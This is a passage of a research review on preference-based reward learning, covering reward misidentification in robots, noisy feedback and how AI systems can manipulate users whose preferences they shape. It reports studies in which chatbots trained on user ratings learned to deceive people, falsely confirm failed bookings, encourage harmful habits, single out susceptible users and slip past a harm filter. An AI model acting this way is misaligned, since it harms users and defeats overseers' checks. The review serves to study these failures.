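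Training people to answer as the formula assumes could also teach the agent the wrong preferences. Zoey, the invented passenger in Mo and colleagues' simulations, hates any ride with even one second of real motion sickness. An interface could teach her to rate a ride by adding up its good and bad moments. Her answers would then fit a weighted sum much better, but the car would learn to choose rides that make her sick for a second if they are otherwise fast enough.

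A formula that fits someone's answers better therefore doesn't show that the interface has clarified what she wants. To find out, a developer could ask her again later without the extra help, or check whether she prefers the resulting behaviour. Wilde and colleagues did the second check when they compared the slider with ordinary choices, and found that better predictions did not bring significantly better ratings. In the correction studies, the researchers chose the desired movement and showed it to everyone, so they could measure how well people communicated a goal they already had, but not whether the method helps someone who is still working out what she wants.

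### Pressing stop

The simplest correction is to press a stop button. A user can press it before she knows what is wrong, which makes it valuable when her preferences are only partly known. But the press gives a learning program only its timing. It lacks the direction and strength of a push on a robot arm, both of which Bobu and colleagues need to judge whether a feature explains the push.

A passenger who presses stop while the car is passing a lorry at high speed with little room to spare may object to the speed, the small gap or the lorry itself, and the press alone leaves all three equally probable. As with comparisons, the car needs to see how she reacts when the three don't all occur together. Suppose that at high speed on an empty road, someone who minds speed would press stop 30% of the time and anyone else 3%. If she presses stop again there, the probability that speed is the reason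 rises from 33% to 83%.

Moments when she doesn't press the button are much weaker evidence. Suppose instead that the car next passes a lorry slowly, with plenty of room, and she does nothing. If someone who minds lorries would press stop there 30% of the time and anyone else 3%, the probability that lorries are the reason falls only from 33% to 27%. She may also be looking at her phone, or may not think a small discomfort is worth stopping for. Losey and colleagues include this reluctance in their model of pushes, which assumes that people weigh a better movement against the effort of correcting the robot. A program that counts every moment without a press as approval will miss mild discomfort.

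The passenger on the cliff road might also press stop while the car is driving perfectly, because she doesn't trust it to take the next bend. A program that attributes the stop to the previous few seconds would then learn to avoid good driving. Dandekar and colleagues' model suggests that the press reflects her expectations of the car as well as her wishes. More information about the car might reassure her, unless she has noticed a real weakness.

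When the user presses the button, the car can stop as soon as it is safe but wait before changing its reward. It can save its sensor data from around each press and compare them with data from similar moments when she was content. If none of its features predicts when she presses the button, engineers can search the recordings for what the moments around the presses have in common. She doesn't have to name the missing feature, but the sensors must have recorded it.

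## Simulated experiments in which the reward rests on the wrong features

In a simulation, researchers write the true reward themselves, so they can use it to answer every comparison, hide it from the agent during training, and then use it to judge the agent's behavior.

Tien and colleagues used simulated robots in what they describe as the first systematic study of how rewards learned from preferences come to depend on the wrong features. Several of the learned rewards predicted new comparisons almost perfectly, but agents trained on them behaved badly, a problem the researchers call reward misidentification.

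### High accuracy, poor behaviour

In one task, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. In the others, a robot feeds someone with a spoon or scratches an itch on someone's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert agent on the true reward, then recorded it while making it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. This gave them 324 runs, from excellent to useless, which make 52,326 possible pairs. They used the true reward to label the better run in each pair, so the labels had no errors. They then trained a neural network to predict these labels, and trained a new agent for a million steps with the network's scores as its only reward.

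The researchers tested the network on pairs drawn from 60 new runs. They also trained an agent on the true reward to show what was achievable. The success rates are averages over three repetitions.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 |

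In all three tasks, the agents in the third column scored higher on the learned reward than the agents that did the task properly, so they had not simply failed to learn. In feeding, they scored 277 on the learned reward and −27 on the true reward, while the successful agent scored 124 and 129.

Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because they exhibit the problem, so the table shows that misidentification can be severe but not how common it is. Misidentification was much milder when they trained a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward still gave the worse agent the higher score. With 7,140 comparisons, the two agents scored about the same, and with 52,326, the better agent scored far higher.

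### How the spoon ends up behind the head

The feeding robot's reward should fall as the spoon gets farther from the mouth on either side. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, negative when the spoon is behind it. Ignoring food and effort, the true reward is like −|d|, but the network learned something closer to −d.

Both formulas give −20 when the spoon is 20 cm in front of the mouth and 0 when it is at the mouth. When the spoon is 15 cm behind the mouth, the true score is −15 but the learned score is +15. The learned reward therefore favours moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

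Most of the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, where the two formulas agree, so the network could get nearly every comparison right without learning that distance counts in both directions. Smoothness and gap are hard to tell apart in the same way when every smoother ride also keeps a longer gap. A few comparisons between feeding someone and reaching behind her head would have been evidence against −d, but the recordings contained little reaching behind the head.

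The scratching robot made a similar mistake about its distance from the itch. Its learned reward also favoured certain movements of two arm joints, so it turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch without scratching it.

### Irrelevant features, wrong answers and hidden causes

The reaching arm failed for a different reason. Its true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving, but the network's inputs also included the angles and speeds of the joints. In the recorded runs, rewards were high slightly more often when the joints moved faster, so the network gave joint speed a small positive weight.

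A small weight can cause serious harm if an agent can make the feature very large. Suppose each unit of speed adds 0.01 points. Two recorded runs with speeds of 2 and 5 then differ by only 0.03 points, which will rarely change a prediction. An arm that spins at a speed of 500 gains 5 points, possibly more than it could earn by reaching the target. Tien and colleagues' arm folded up and spun. The network correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, but scored a folded arm that spun fast enough above both.

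The arm did much better when the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs, and each one they left in made it worse. This complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to give a robot too many features rather than too few. Their simulated robot kept receiving orders, so it could eventually learn that an extra feature didn't matter. A reward learned once from a fixed set of recordings isn't corrected in this way when the agent starts to behave in new ways. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help the feeding robot, because its network misused a relevant one, the distance from the mouth.

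To study the effect of mistakes, Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect person. One chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with a β of 1, one gave more weight to the end of each run, one skipped pairs in which both runs were bad, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Agents trained on these answers did far worse than agents trained on error-free answers, although the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. For two of the four kinds, accuracy was at least as high as with error-free answers.

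The person who followed the formula gave the wrong answer in fewer than 3% of comparisons. Collecting more of these answers seemed to make the agent worse, even though the share of mistakes hardly changed. So a user who answers carefully almost every time could still end up with a badly behaved agent, and more ratings might not help her.

Hidden causes did the most damage in the feeding task. When the researchers withheld information about the food from the reward model, the success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. (The 97% is well above the 60% in the table, possibly because this comparison used a larger network, which helped in this task.)

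An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, because its score fell whenever it spilled some. The reward model needs information that the policy doesn't need. A car might learn to drive in a way that suits its passenger without measuring what bothers her, but only if it were trained on her true reward.

Training on the scratching task failed even when the network had every relevant input, no irrelevant ones and perfect answers to tens of thousands of comparisons. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the itch, has moved since its last touch and doesn't press too hard, and the network never learned to combine these conditions. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one hand-designed input that recorded whether a scratch had happened.

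### Why accurate predictions give no warning

The test comparisons came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training comparisons. Few of them showed a spoon behind a head or an arm spinning at full speed, so a network could give those cases very wrong scores and still pass the test. Reinforcement learning then pushes the agent towards the cases where the learned score is too high.

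Tien and colleagues measured this effect with EPIC, a distance between two rewards that ignores harmless differences such as scale. On the recorded runs, the reward learned by a larger network was closer to the true reward than the one learned by a smaller network (0.21 against 0.23). On the behaviour that emerged during training, it was further away (0.71 against 0.60). A developer who judged the two only by the recordings would have picked the worse reward. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons also led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

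EPIC can't provide this warning in a real product, because it requires the true reward. Tien and colleagues therefore tried to keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour. They trained a second network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and added a penalty for it to the reward. The agent found ways to score well on the combined reward too, and performed even worse.

The researchers also tried collecting new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest agent, compared them with each other and with the older runs, and updated the reward. The reward model still predicted answers well, but the agent still performed badly. They call this a preliminary exploration, and other ways of choosing the new runs might work better. Developers can at least watch the trained agent, because they can see that something has gone wrong when an arm is folded up and spinning,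 even if they don't know the true reward.

### Comparisons that break a coincidence

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied agents whose rewards come only from existing recordings. They designed six small grid tasks, each with a misleading coincidence. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal, and the water ripples when the agent moves. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop, still water coincides with success. The reward model may then learn to value still water, so an agent trained on that reward can earn it by standing still anywhere.

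In their method, IMPEC, a person helps rank the recorded runs from best to worst. The program picks the run whose rank is expected to reveal the most about the reward. A run in which the agent stopped somewhere other than the goal would be a good candidate, because it separates success from still water. The person compares that run with a few others, and the program infers the remaining comparisons from the ranking. If seven runs are already ranked, three answers are enough to place an eighth, which gives the program all seven comparisons between the new run and the others.

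In a task where the agent also had to avoid lava, the average true reward was 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with ordinary comparisons. Results with ordinary comparisons varied widely between the five repetitions, depending on whether the reward model had learned the coincidence. In a task where the agent had to find the right door, every method did badly. Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence for IMPEC's advantage is not particularly strong.

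They also warn that the method may be sensitive to wrong answers. Suppose the eighth run is the best, but the person mistakenly ranks it below the middle one. Even if her other two answers are right, the run ends up fifth, and four of the seven new comparisons are wrong. IMPEC also depends on what the recordings contain. If every recorded agent stopped only at the goal, no comparison could separate the goal from the still water.

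Such coincidences can be dangerous even when the reward is correct. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which an agent had to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent was rewarded for collecting the coin, but it could learn to run to the right instead.

### Mistakes that depend on what a person sees

Some engineers try to remove wrong answers before they affect the reward. RIME, a program from 2024, keeps answers that roughly agree with the reward model's current prediction and reverses some that disagree strongly. This can work when mistakes are spread evenly across all comparisons, because only the correct answers then form a pattern.

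Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on mistakes that do form a pattern. They simulated three walking or running robots, used the true reward to compare pairs of runs, and then reversed between 10% and 40% of the answers. In some tests, they reversed the answers for pairs that were hard to judge, such as runs that looked alike or differed greatly in the force on the joints. In others, they chose pairs that the reward model scored almost equally, or combined two of these rules.

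With 10% of answers wrong, agents scored lower on average with patterned mistakes than with random ones in 20 of 24 cases. With 30% wrong, the running robot scored 473 with random mistakes but only 182 when the mistakes fell on pairs that the reward model scored almost equally. Li and colleagues conclude that patterned mistakes are generally harder to detect, but they infer this from the agents' lower scores. Those scores varied a lot between the five repetitions, so some of the 20 differences may be due to chance.

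Some patterned mistakes do less harm than random ones. With 30% of answers wrong, one walking robot scored 625 when the mistakes depended on joint forces and 363 when they were random. Mistakes about nearly identical runs can also be fairly harmless, since it matters little which of the two gets the higher reward. In a pole-balancing task, a small AI model that judged images was wrong 46% of the time, mostly about similar images. The agent still scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of answers was wrong at random.

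RIME's filter for wrong answers often failed to help. Li and colleagues compared RIME with three methods that don't try to remove wrong answers, and RIME was not the best method in 94% of the tests with the running robot.

Such a filter could fail completely for the passenger who reads her phone and judges rides only by how they feel. The reward model would learn to predict her mistaken answers, and the program might then treat them as correct and reverse the few answers in which she did notice the gap to the vehicle ahead.

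### Correcting feedback with a small trusted set

Instead of filtering out doubtful answers, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, correct them with the help of a small set of answers that they assume to be right. Their method uses ratings of single chatbot replies, similar to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each reply, it estimates the probability μ that a person would rate it bad if it were good, and the probability ν that she would rate it good if it were bad. It then corrects the rating r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad:

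corrected rating = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1 for some reply. The correction changes a good rating to 1.29 and a bad one to −0.14. If the reply is good, 80% of its ratings will be good, and the corrected ratings will average 1. If it is bad, 10% will be good, and the corrected ratings will average 0. The correction therefore removes the bias on average, provided the two probabilities are right.

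The program looks for probabilities that make the corrected ratings match the trusted ones on replies with similar content. It then trains the reward model with a version of the same correction that allows for some replies being harder to judge than others. An assistant that books a meeting for 2 p.m. when the user asked for 10 a.m. has clearly made a mistake, while people may disagree about which of two sensible replies is better.

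Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three sets of rated replies. They kept 5% of the training ratings as the trusted set and reversed some of the others, with a different probability for each reply. On the helpfulness set, the corrected reward model explained 34% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 29% for the best alternative. Without correction, the model did worse than always predicting the average rating. When the researchers assumed the same error rate for every reply, the corrected model explained only 10% of the variation. However, some alternatives had a smaller average error than CleanRM on all three sets.

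A better reward model does not guarantee better behaviour, so it is useful that Pan and colleagues also trained chatbots on the results. On one safety test, a chatbot scored 0.794 when trained with CleanRM and 0.665 when trained with the uncorrected ratings.

Getting a trusted set is the main difficulty when users only partly know what they want. Pan and colleagues suggest using expert checks or repeated ratings. An expert can check the time of a meeting but not whether a ride felt unsafe, and rating the same ride again would not correct a passenger's habit of judging without watching the road. A few rides might give a better trusted set if, after each one, the car showed the passenger how close it had come to other vehicles before she rated the ride.

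The method can also treat a difference in taste as a mistake. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, one reply gives practical help and the other offers reassurance. They suppose the practical reply is the true preference and count votes for the reassuring one as errors. If someone really wanted reassurance, the correction would remove that preference instead of recovering it.

Sorting users into groups can preserve some of these differences. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained one reward for each group of users with similar preferences. They simulated 30 users who each rated 50 or 100 short clips of a robot. Using three or five groups generally worked better for these users, including the least satisfied 30%, than using one shared reward or a separate reward for each person. Grouping helps because 50 ratings are too few to learn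 one person's reward reliably, while a shared reward ignores users' disagreements.

### When preferences change

Correcting old answers does not help if the user has changed her mind since giving them. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in this situation. The agents run on a language model, and most keep written notes about each user instead of learning a reward. Some can ask a question before acting if a request is unclear and their notes don't resolve it. Others act without asking but update their notes when the user corrects them. The researchers also tested agents that do both and agents that keep no notes.

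Language models played 40 users of a household robot and 20 online shoppers. For example, Alex, one of the robot's users, usually wanted black coffee but preferred herbal tea when drowsy. After the agents had learned about these users and taken a test, the researchers changed the users' preferences, so that a drowsy Alex now wanted an energy drink. The agents then had a second training period and another test. They received no feedback during either test.

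| Agent | Household success before change | Household success after change | Shopping success before change | Shopping success after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Accepts correction afterwards | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household task, the agent that could only ask did worse than one with no notes. Once it wrote down that Alex wanted tea when drowsy, the request seemed clear, so it stopped asking and kept bringing tea.

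In the shopping task, the success rate of the agent that could only ask rose from 34% to 56%, so asking alone did not fail in the same way there. Every agent with notes improved in this task, perhaps because they had learned little in the first period and so had fewer wrong notes to replace. But the agent that could only ask was still 14 percentage points behind the one that did both.

Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent needs some signal after acting if nothing in a request reveals that the user's preference has changed. Suppose an agent performs 100 tasks, each with two options, and the right option switches once at a random time. An agent that neither asks questions nor learns from corrections will make at least 25 mistakes on average. An agent that updates after its first mistake needs to make only that mistake.

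The proof assumes that the user notices the mistake, that her correction identifies the right action, and that one mistake is acceptable. The last assumption is reasonable when the agent is choosing a drink, but not when it is driving a passenger who has become frightened of following other cars closely since her last trip. The agent could instead ask again occasionally, even when its notes seem clear. It would sometimes catch a change before making a mistake, but it would also ask many unnecessary questions.

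### What simulated teachers leave out

Real users may not have the complete preferences that researchers give to simulated ones. Each of Kim and colleagues' 30 simulated users gives fixed weights to three features, such as stable posture and keeping to a target speed. Liang and colleagues write their simulated users' preferences into the language model's instructions, so these users can always explain what they want. Their experiment therefore probably makes asking questions look more effective than it would be with people who can't say why they dislike something.

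Kim and colleagues altered 16% or 28% of ratings using five kinds of error, and left tests with real people for later. None of their simulated users gets tired, misunderstands the question or becomes more tolerant of hard braking after a month of it. Li and colleagues also say that user studies are needed to learn how often non-experts make the patterned mistakes they simulated. Until those studies are done, nobody knows which of their noise levels is realistic, or whether real mistakes depend on the same features.

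Simulations can also make people look less helpful than they are. Tien and colleagues' simulated person could only pick the better of two runs. A real patient would stop the robot when the spoon went past her face, and could tell an engineer what was wrong.

A real passenger would never answer 52,326 comparisons. If she made two trips a day and compared them each evening, she would need 143 years, and even the smallest set, of 780 comparisons, would take her more than two years. A method for real users has to learn from far fewer answers, and from the explanations and interruptions that these simulations exclude.

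Real users also respond to the agent that is learning from them. In these experiments, a simulated user's preferences change only when the researchers change them, so the agent cannot make her easier to please.

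## Language models trained on simulated users they can influence

A car can improve its passenger's ratings by braking more gently, or by braking hard every day until she stops minding. If the reward is the sum of her ratings, training favours whichever method produces the higher total. This can happen without anyone programming the car to change her, because training reinforces whatever the car did before her ratings rose, whether they rose because she became more tolerant or because traffic was lighter.

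In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If developers train the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries pleases her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, and Alice ends up content with a life that would have horrified her at the start.

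### A reward that depends on the agent's actions

In the usual model of reinforcement learning, one reward function judges every step. Carroll and colleagues use a family of reward functions R_θ instead, where θ is the person's state of mind. It covers anything that affects how she judges the agent, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both the outside situation s and her state of mind, with probability

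T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The same action can now have several scores, one for each state of mind, so someone has to decide which score counts.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal if the system stops. Each step has these scores:

| Who judges | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
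|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 whichever preferences are used, because his never change. Showing him the theories every time earns −300 by his initial preferences and 300 by his final ones. By his current preferences at each step, it earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. So a system that follows his initial preferences leaves him alone, while one that follows his final or current preferences converts him.

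The earlier preferences are not always the safer choice. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward, it will keep him one and convert him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

They adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which all three standards recommend something different. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that follows his earlier preferences always encourages him to write, and one that follows his current preferences leaves him alone. One that follows his final preferences encourages him until the last step and then stops, probably because Derek then gives up poetry, regains his ambition and looks back on his years as a poet with approval.

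### Is converting Bob really a mistake?

Someone could argue from these numbers that the system should convert Bob, because he lives through each step and gains more than he loses over the three steps. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument adds up scores from two different states of mind, which makes sense only if a point means the same in both.

Feedback gives little reason to think so. If conspiracy theorists answered more consistently without having stronger preferences, a program with a fixed β would still treat that as a sign of stronger ones and give Bob's later preferences more weight. The earlier and later Bob could also each exaggerate his scores to get his way.

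Carroll and colleagues describe a second case with the same structure and scores. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised she is glad of them and wants more. Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but a formula that uses only these scores must give the same recommendation in both cases.

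More detail, such as how each person feels about being changed, could distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant for a system that handles open-ended situations.

### Planning further ahead

A system that looks only one step ahead has fewer ways to influence people, and less reason to. By his current preferences, converting Bob earns 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, so converting him earns more only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple case with two states of mind, where the change can't be reversed. If the changed person can be kept more satisfied per step, on average, than the original person ever could be, a system that follows current preferences and plans far enough ahead will always change the person.

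But planning further ahead can also discourage influence, so no planning distance removes every reason to influence people. A system that looks only at the next click will serve clickbait, while one that plans ahead may avoid it because clickbait makes people distrust the recommendations later. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

### Eight objectives

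Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count. The table shows what each rule recommends for Bob, who starts as a sceptic, and for Derek.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at each step | Convert | Leave alone |
| Final | Those he ends with | Convert | Encourage, then stop |
| Initial | Those he starts with | Leave alone | Encourage |
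| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time | Those he has at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Those he has now, for the next step only | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
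| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Leave alone | Leave alone |

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences. Among those policies, it picks one that no other beats under one set without being worse under another. It is the safest of the eight, but doing nothing is often the only policy it allows. It would rule out nudging Diana, and could also rule out much of what a therapist or teacher does, since their work is partly to change people.

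Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. Their toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The examples also assume that the system knows every set of preferences and how its actions change them. A real system would have a harder task because it would have to learn both. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

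Many existing training methods resemble the riskier objectives. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time follows current preferences, and a chatbot trained on ratings people give after reading its answers roughly follows final preferences.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot's reward comes from users it can mislead or indulge. They call the result feedback gaming, meaning behaviour that earns good feedback without serving the user. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe, in four kinds of conversation with 28 sub-environments:

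- In 12, the user talks to a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling or anger, and wants approval for giving in to it.
- In eight, the user asks whether to try something risky, and may then do it.
- In four, the chatbot tries to book something such as a flight or hotel, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- In four, the user asks a political question that reveals an opinion.

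Other language models played the users. After each answer, a model gave a score from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to give more answers like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, and repeated the process with the new version.

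Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Selecting only the top-scoring sixteenth of answers as thumbs-up examples helps explain the speed. If 5% of a chatbot's answers indulge the user and these always score highest, they make up 80% of the thumbs-up examples, because a sixteenth is 6.25% of all answers.

The therapy chatbot learned to encourage users to do what they were trying to resist. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of risky choices, which made users much more likely to go ahead. When a booking failed, the booking chatbot claimed that the booking had succeeded, ignored the error or suggested that the user might not want to book after all. The political chatbot came to agree strongly with any opinion, however extreme.

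Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations and in political ones, where it strongly tended to agree with users. In a later version of the therapy experiment, the share of conversations with susceptible users that were harmful rose to 100% on the most dangerous topics. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, made most of these judgments, so the figures depend partly on what it classified as harmful.

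The same thing happened with three versions of another model, Gemma-2, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters compared with Llama's 8 billion. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one small model, though all these models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

### When one user in fifty is susceptible

Most people in therapy would not reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues also mixed susceptible users with users who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others properly.

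Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate a harmful answer 9 and a sensible one 5, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. The average rating is 7.94 if everyone gets sensible answers, 2.14 if everyone gets harmful ones, and 8.02 if only the susceptible users get harmful ones. Targeting those users is the best policy by only 0.08 points, so a developer who watched average satisfaction would hardly notice the targeting.

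To target susceptible users, the chatbot has to tell them apart from the others. In the main experiment, its notes on each user described the susceptible ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues then tried other cues. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target them even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. When the two groups began with identical messages, it had to learn who was susceptible from the conversation itself and made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

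These other tests used a population in which half the users were susceptible, which makes targeting easier. With the ratings above, a harmful answer has the higher expected rating only if the user is more than 60% likely to be susceptible. A clue that is ten times as common among susceptible users as among other users raises that probability from 50% to 91%, but from 2% to only 17%. To raise it from 2% to 60%, the clue would have to be more than 73 times as common. The 2% result shows that a chatbot can target a small minority when it has strong clues, but not that it could do so from a few ambiguous remarks.

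Real assistants may well have strong clues about their users, since many keep notes on them to personalise answers. The same notes could help an assistant suit a user or exploit her. A model judged by paid annotators usually knows nothing about the one who will judge its answer, so it can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but not ones that fit a particular person. The usual arguments for user feedback leave out this advantage of paid annotators.

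### Harm that standard tests miss

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The chatbots' scores often barely changed from the original model's, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy chatbot scored the same. The test questions contain nothing to suggest a susceptible user, so they don't trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend checking answers in the kinds of conversation used for training, but only the developer can easily do that.

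Williams and colleagues also asked one therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often included plans to hide the drawbacks from her. The chatbot had not written out its reasoning during training, so training had changed that reasoning without rewarding it directly. Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, and they had used an extreme prompt to get detailed explanations.

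### Two remedies

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using existing collections of good and bad answers. It did not help much, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. But it raised scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have concluded the problem was under control. The two kinds of data may not conflict, since a model can behave well on typical safety questions and badly with users who reward bad behavior.

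The second remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions. One gave the filter a general instruction to find harmful behaviour, and another gave it a written set of principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above a low threshold, and the last used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the better ones did not add up when they were combined.

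In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most harmful answers, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Users may never suspect this, whereas they would discover a false confirmation when they arrived without a ticket.

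The filter missed this even though its input included the failed booking and it was instructed to treat hidden errors as deception. As with the penalty Tien and colleagues added for their robots, training reinforced behaviour that the added check failed to catch. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a stronger filter would catch more, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering can't work.

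### How realistic are the users?

One objection is that the researchers built the problem into their simulated users. They instructed the models that played susceptible users to reward harmful answers, and in the advice conversations, users who took the risk always had a good experience. The booking tool also failed every time. Williams and colleagues admit that this is partly unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can arise in plausible settings, not how often it does.

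They also argue that only a few real users need to behave this way. People like answers that agree with them, rate an answer before its consequences appear, and can't see everything an assistant does. A few may even reward harmful answers on purpose. The 2% experiment makes this a strong reply, at least when the assistant has good clues about who is susceptible. Finding out how many real users approve of harmful conversations would require logs of their ratings.

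Williams and colleagues did not test with real users because repeatedly retraining a chatbot on their feedback would have been expensive and, given the topics, possibly unethical. They point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. OpenAI's overly agreeable ChatGPT update of April 2025 also suggests that the risk exists outside simulations.

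The reply does not cover the quality of the simulated ratings. In three of the four kinds of conversation, the simulated user was the same model as the untrained chatbot, so the chatbot may have learned to please that model in ways that would not please a person. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) gives a reason to worry about this, because its chatbots learned to exploit a small judge model with very long answers, repeated reassurance and unnecessary questions. A length-based reward stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All the tricks worked less well on a much stronger model, Claude-4.5-Opus. People might also be harder to fool than an 8-billion-parameter model, though they are busier and more emotional.

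The experiment also tested only part of Carroll and colleagues' theory. The therapy and political users already held the wishes and opinions that the chatbot flattered. The chatbot gave only one answer per conversation, so it exploited users' feedback but had no time to change what they wanted. Williams and colleagues also make this distinction, and reserve the term feedback tampering for deeper and more lasting changes to a user.

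The advice conversations come closest to such changes, because the user's choice affects her later ratings. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. It is still unknown whether a chatbot would learn to change a user gradually over months, as the system does with Bob.

### Realistic replies and later judgments

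*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a study of misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences, describes training with simulated users as a promising approach that more researchers are adopting. The quality of the simulation therefore affects products as well as experiments.

One improvement is to train the simulator on what real users wrote. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) first trains a model to copy users' replies, then improves it by reinforcement learning with scores from a judge model. Like a chatbot, a simulator trained this way can learn to exploit its source of reward, and there were attempts to exploit the judge in preliminary experiments. A simulator that writes like a user also may not rate answers like one. To test for feedback gaming, it would have to reproduce the cases where people approve of something that is bad for them.

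Developers could also train directly against deception, as *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes. This requires a reliable way to recognise deception. The booking experiment shows how hard that can be, because every statement the chatbot makes about the weather may be true.

Another proposal changes when people judge an answer. *RLHS* (2025) simulates what happens after a conversation, so that the feedback can reflect the consequences. This should help with bookings, because a user who learns that she has no ticket will rate the conversation badly, whatever the chatbot told her. It could also help with advice, if the simulation runs long enough to include the harm.

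Asking people to judge an agent's influence in hindsight does not help when that influence has changed what they want. After becoming a conspiracy theorist, Bob rates the change at 300, and Alice, now content, approves of the assistant that talked her out of her diet. Carroll and colleagues regard judging by final preferences as the objective most open to manipulation, because it ignores what the person wanted before.

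A developer could ask for both judgments, one in advance and one in hindsight, and reward only what passes both. This rule would work well for a failed booking, because the user wants to know the truth both before and after it. It would also protect Bob. But it would stop the trainer from nudging Diana, unless she had agreed to it while she was energised and that agreement still counted when she was tired. Alice gave her assistant this kind of instruction, and the assistant still has to decide what to do when she asks for fast food.

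## Products trained on their users' reactions

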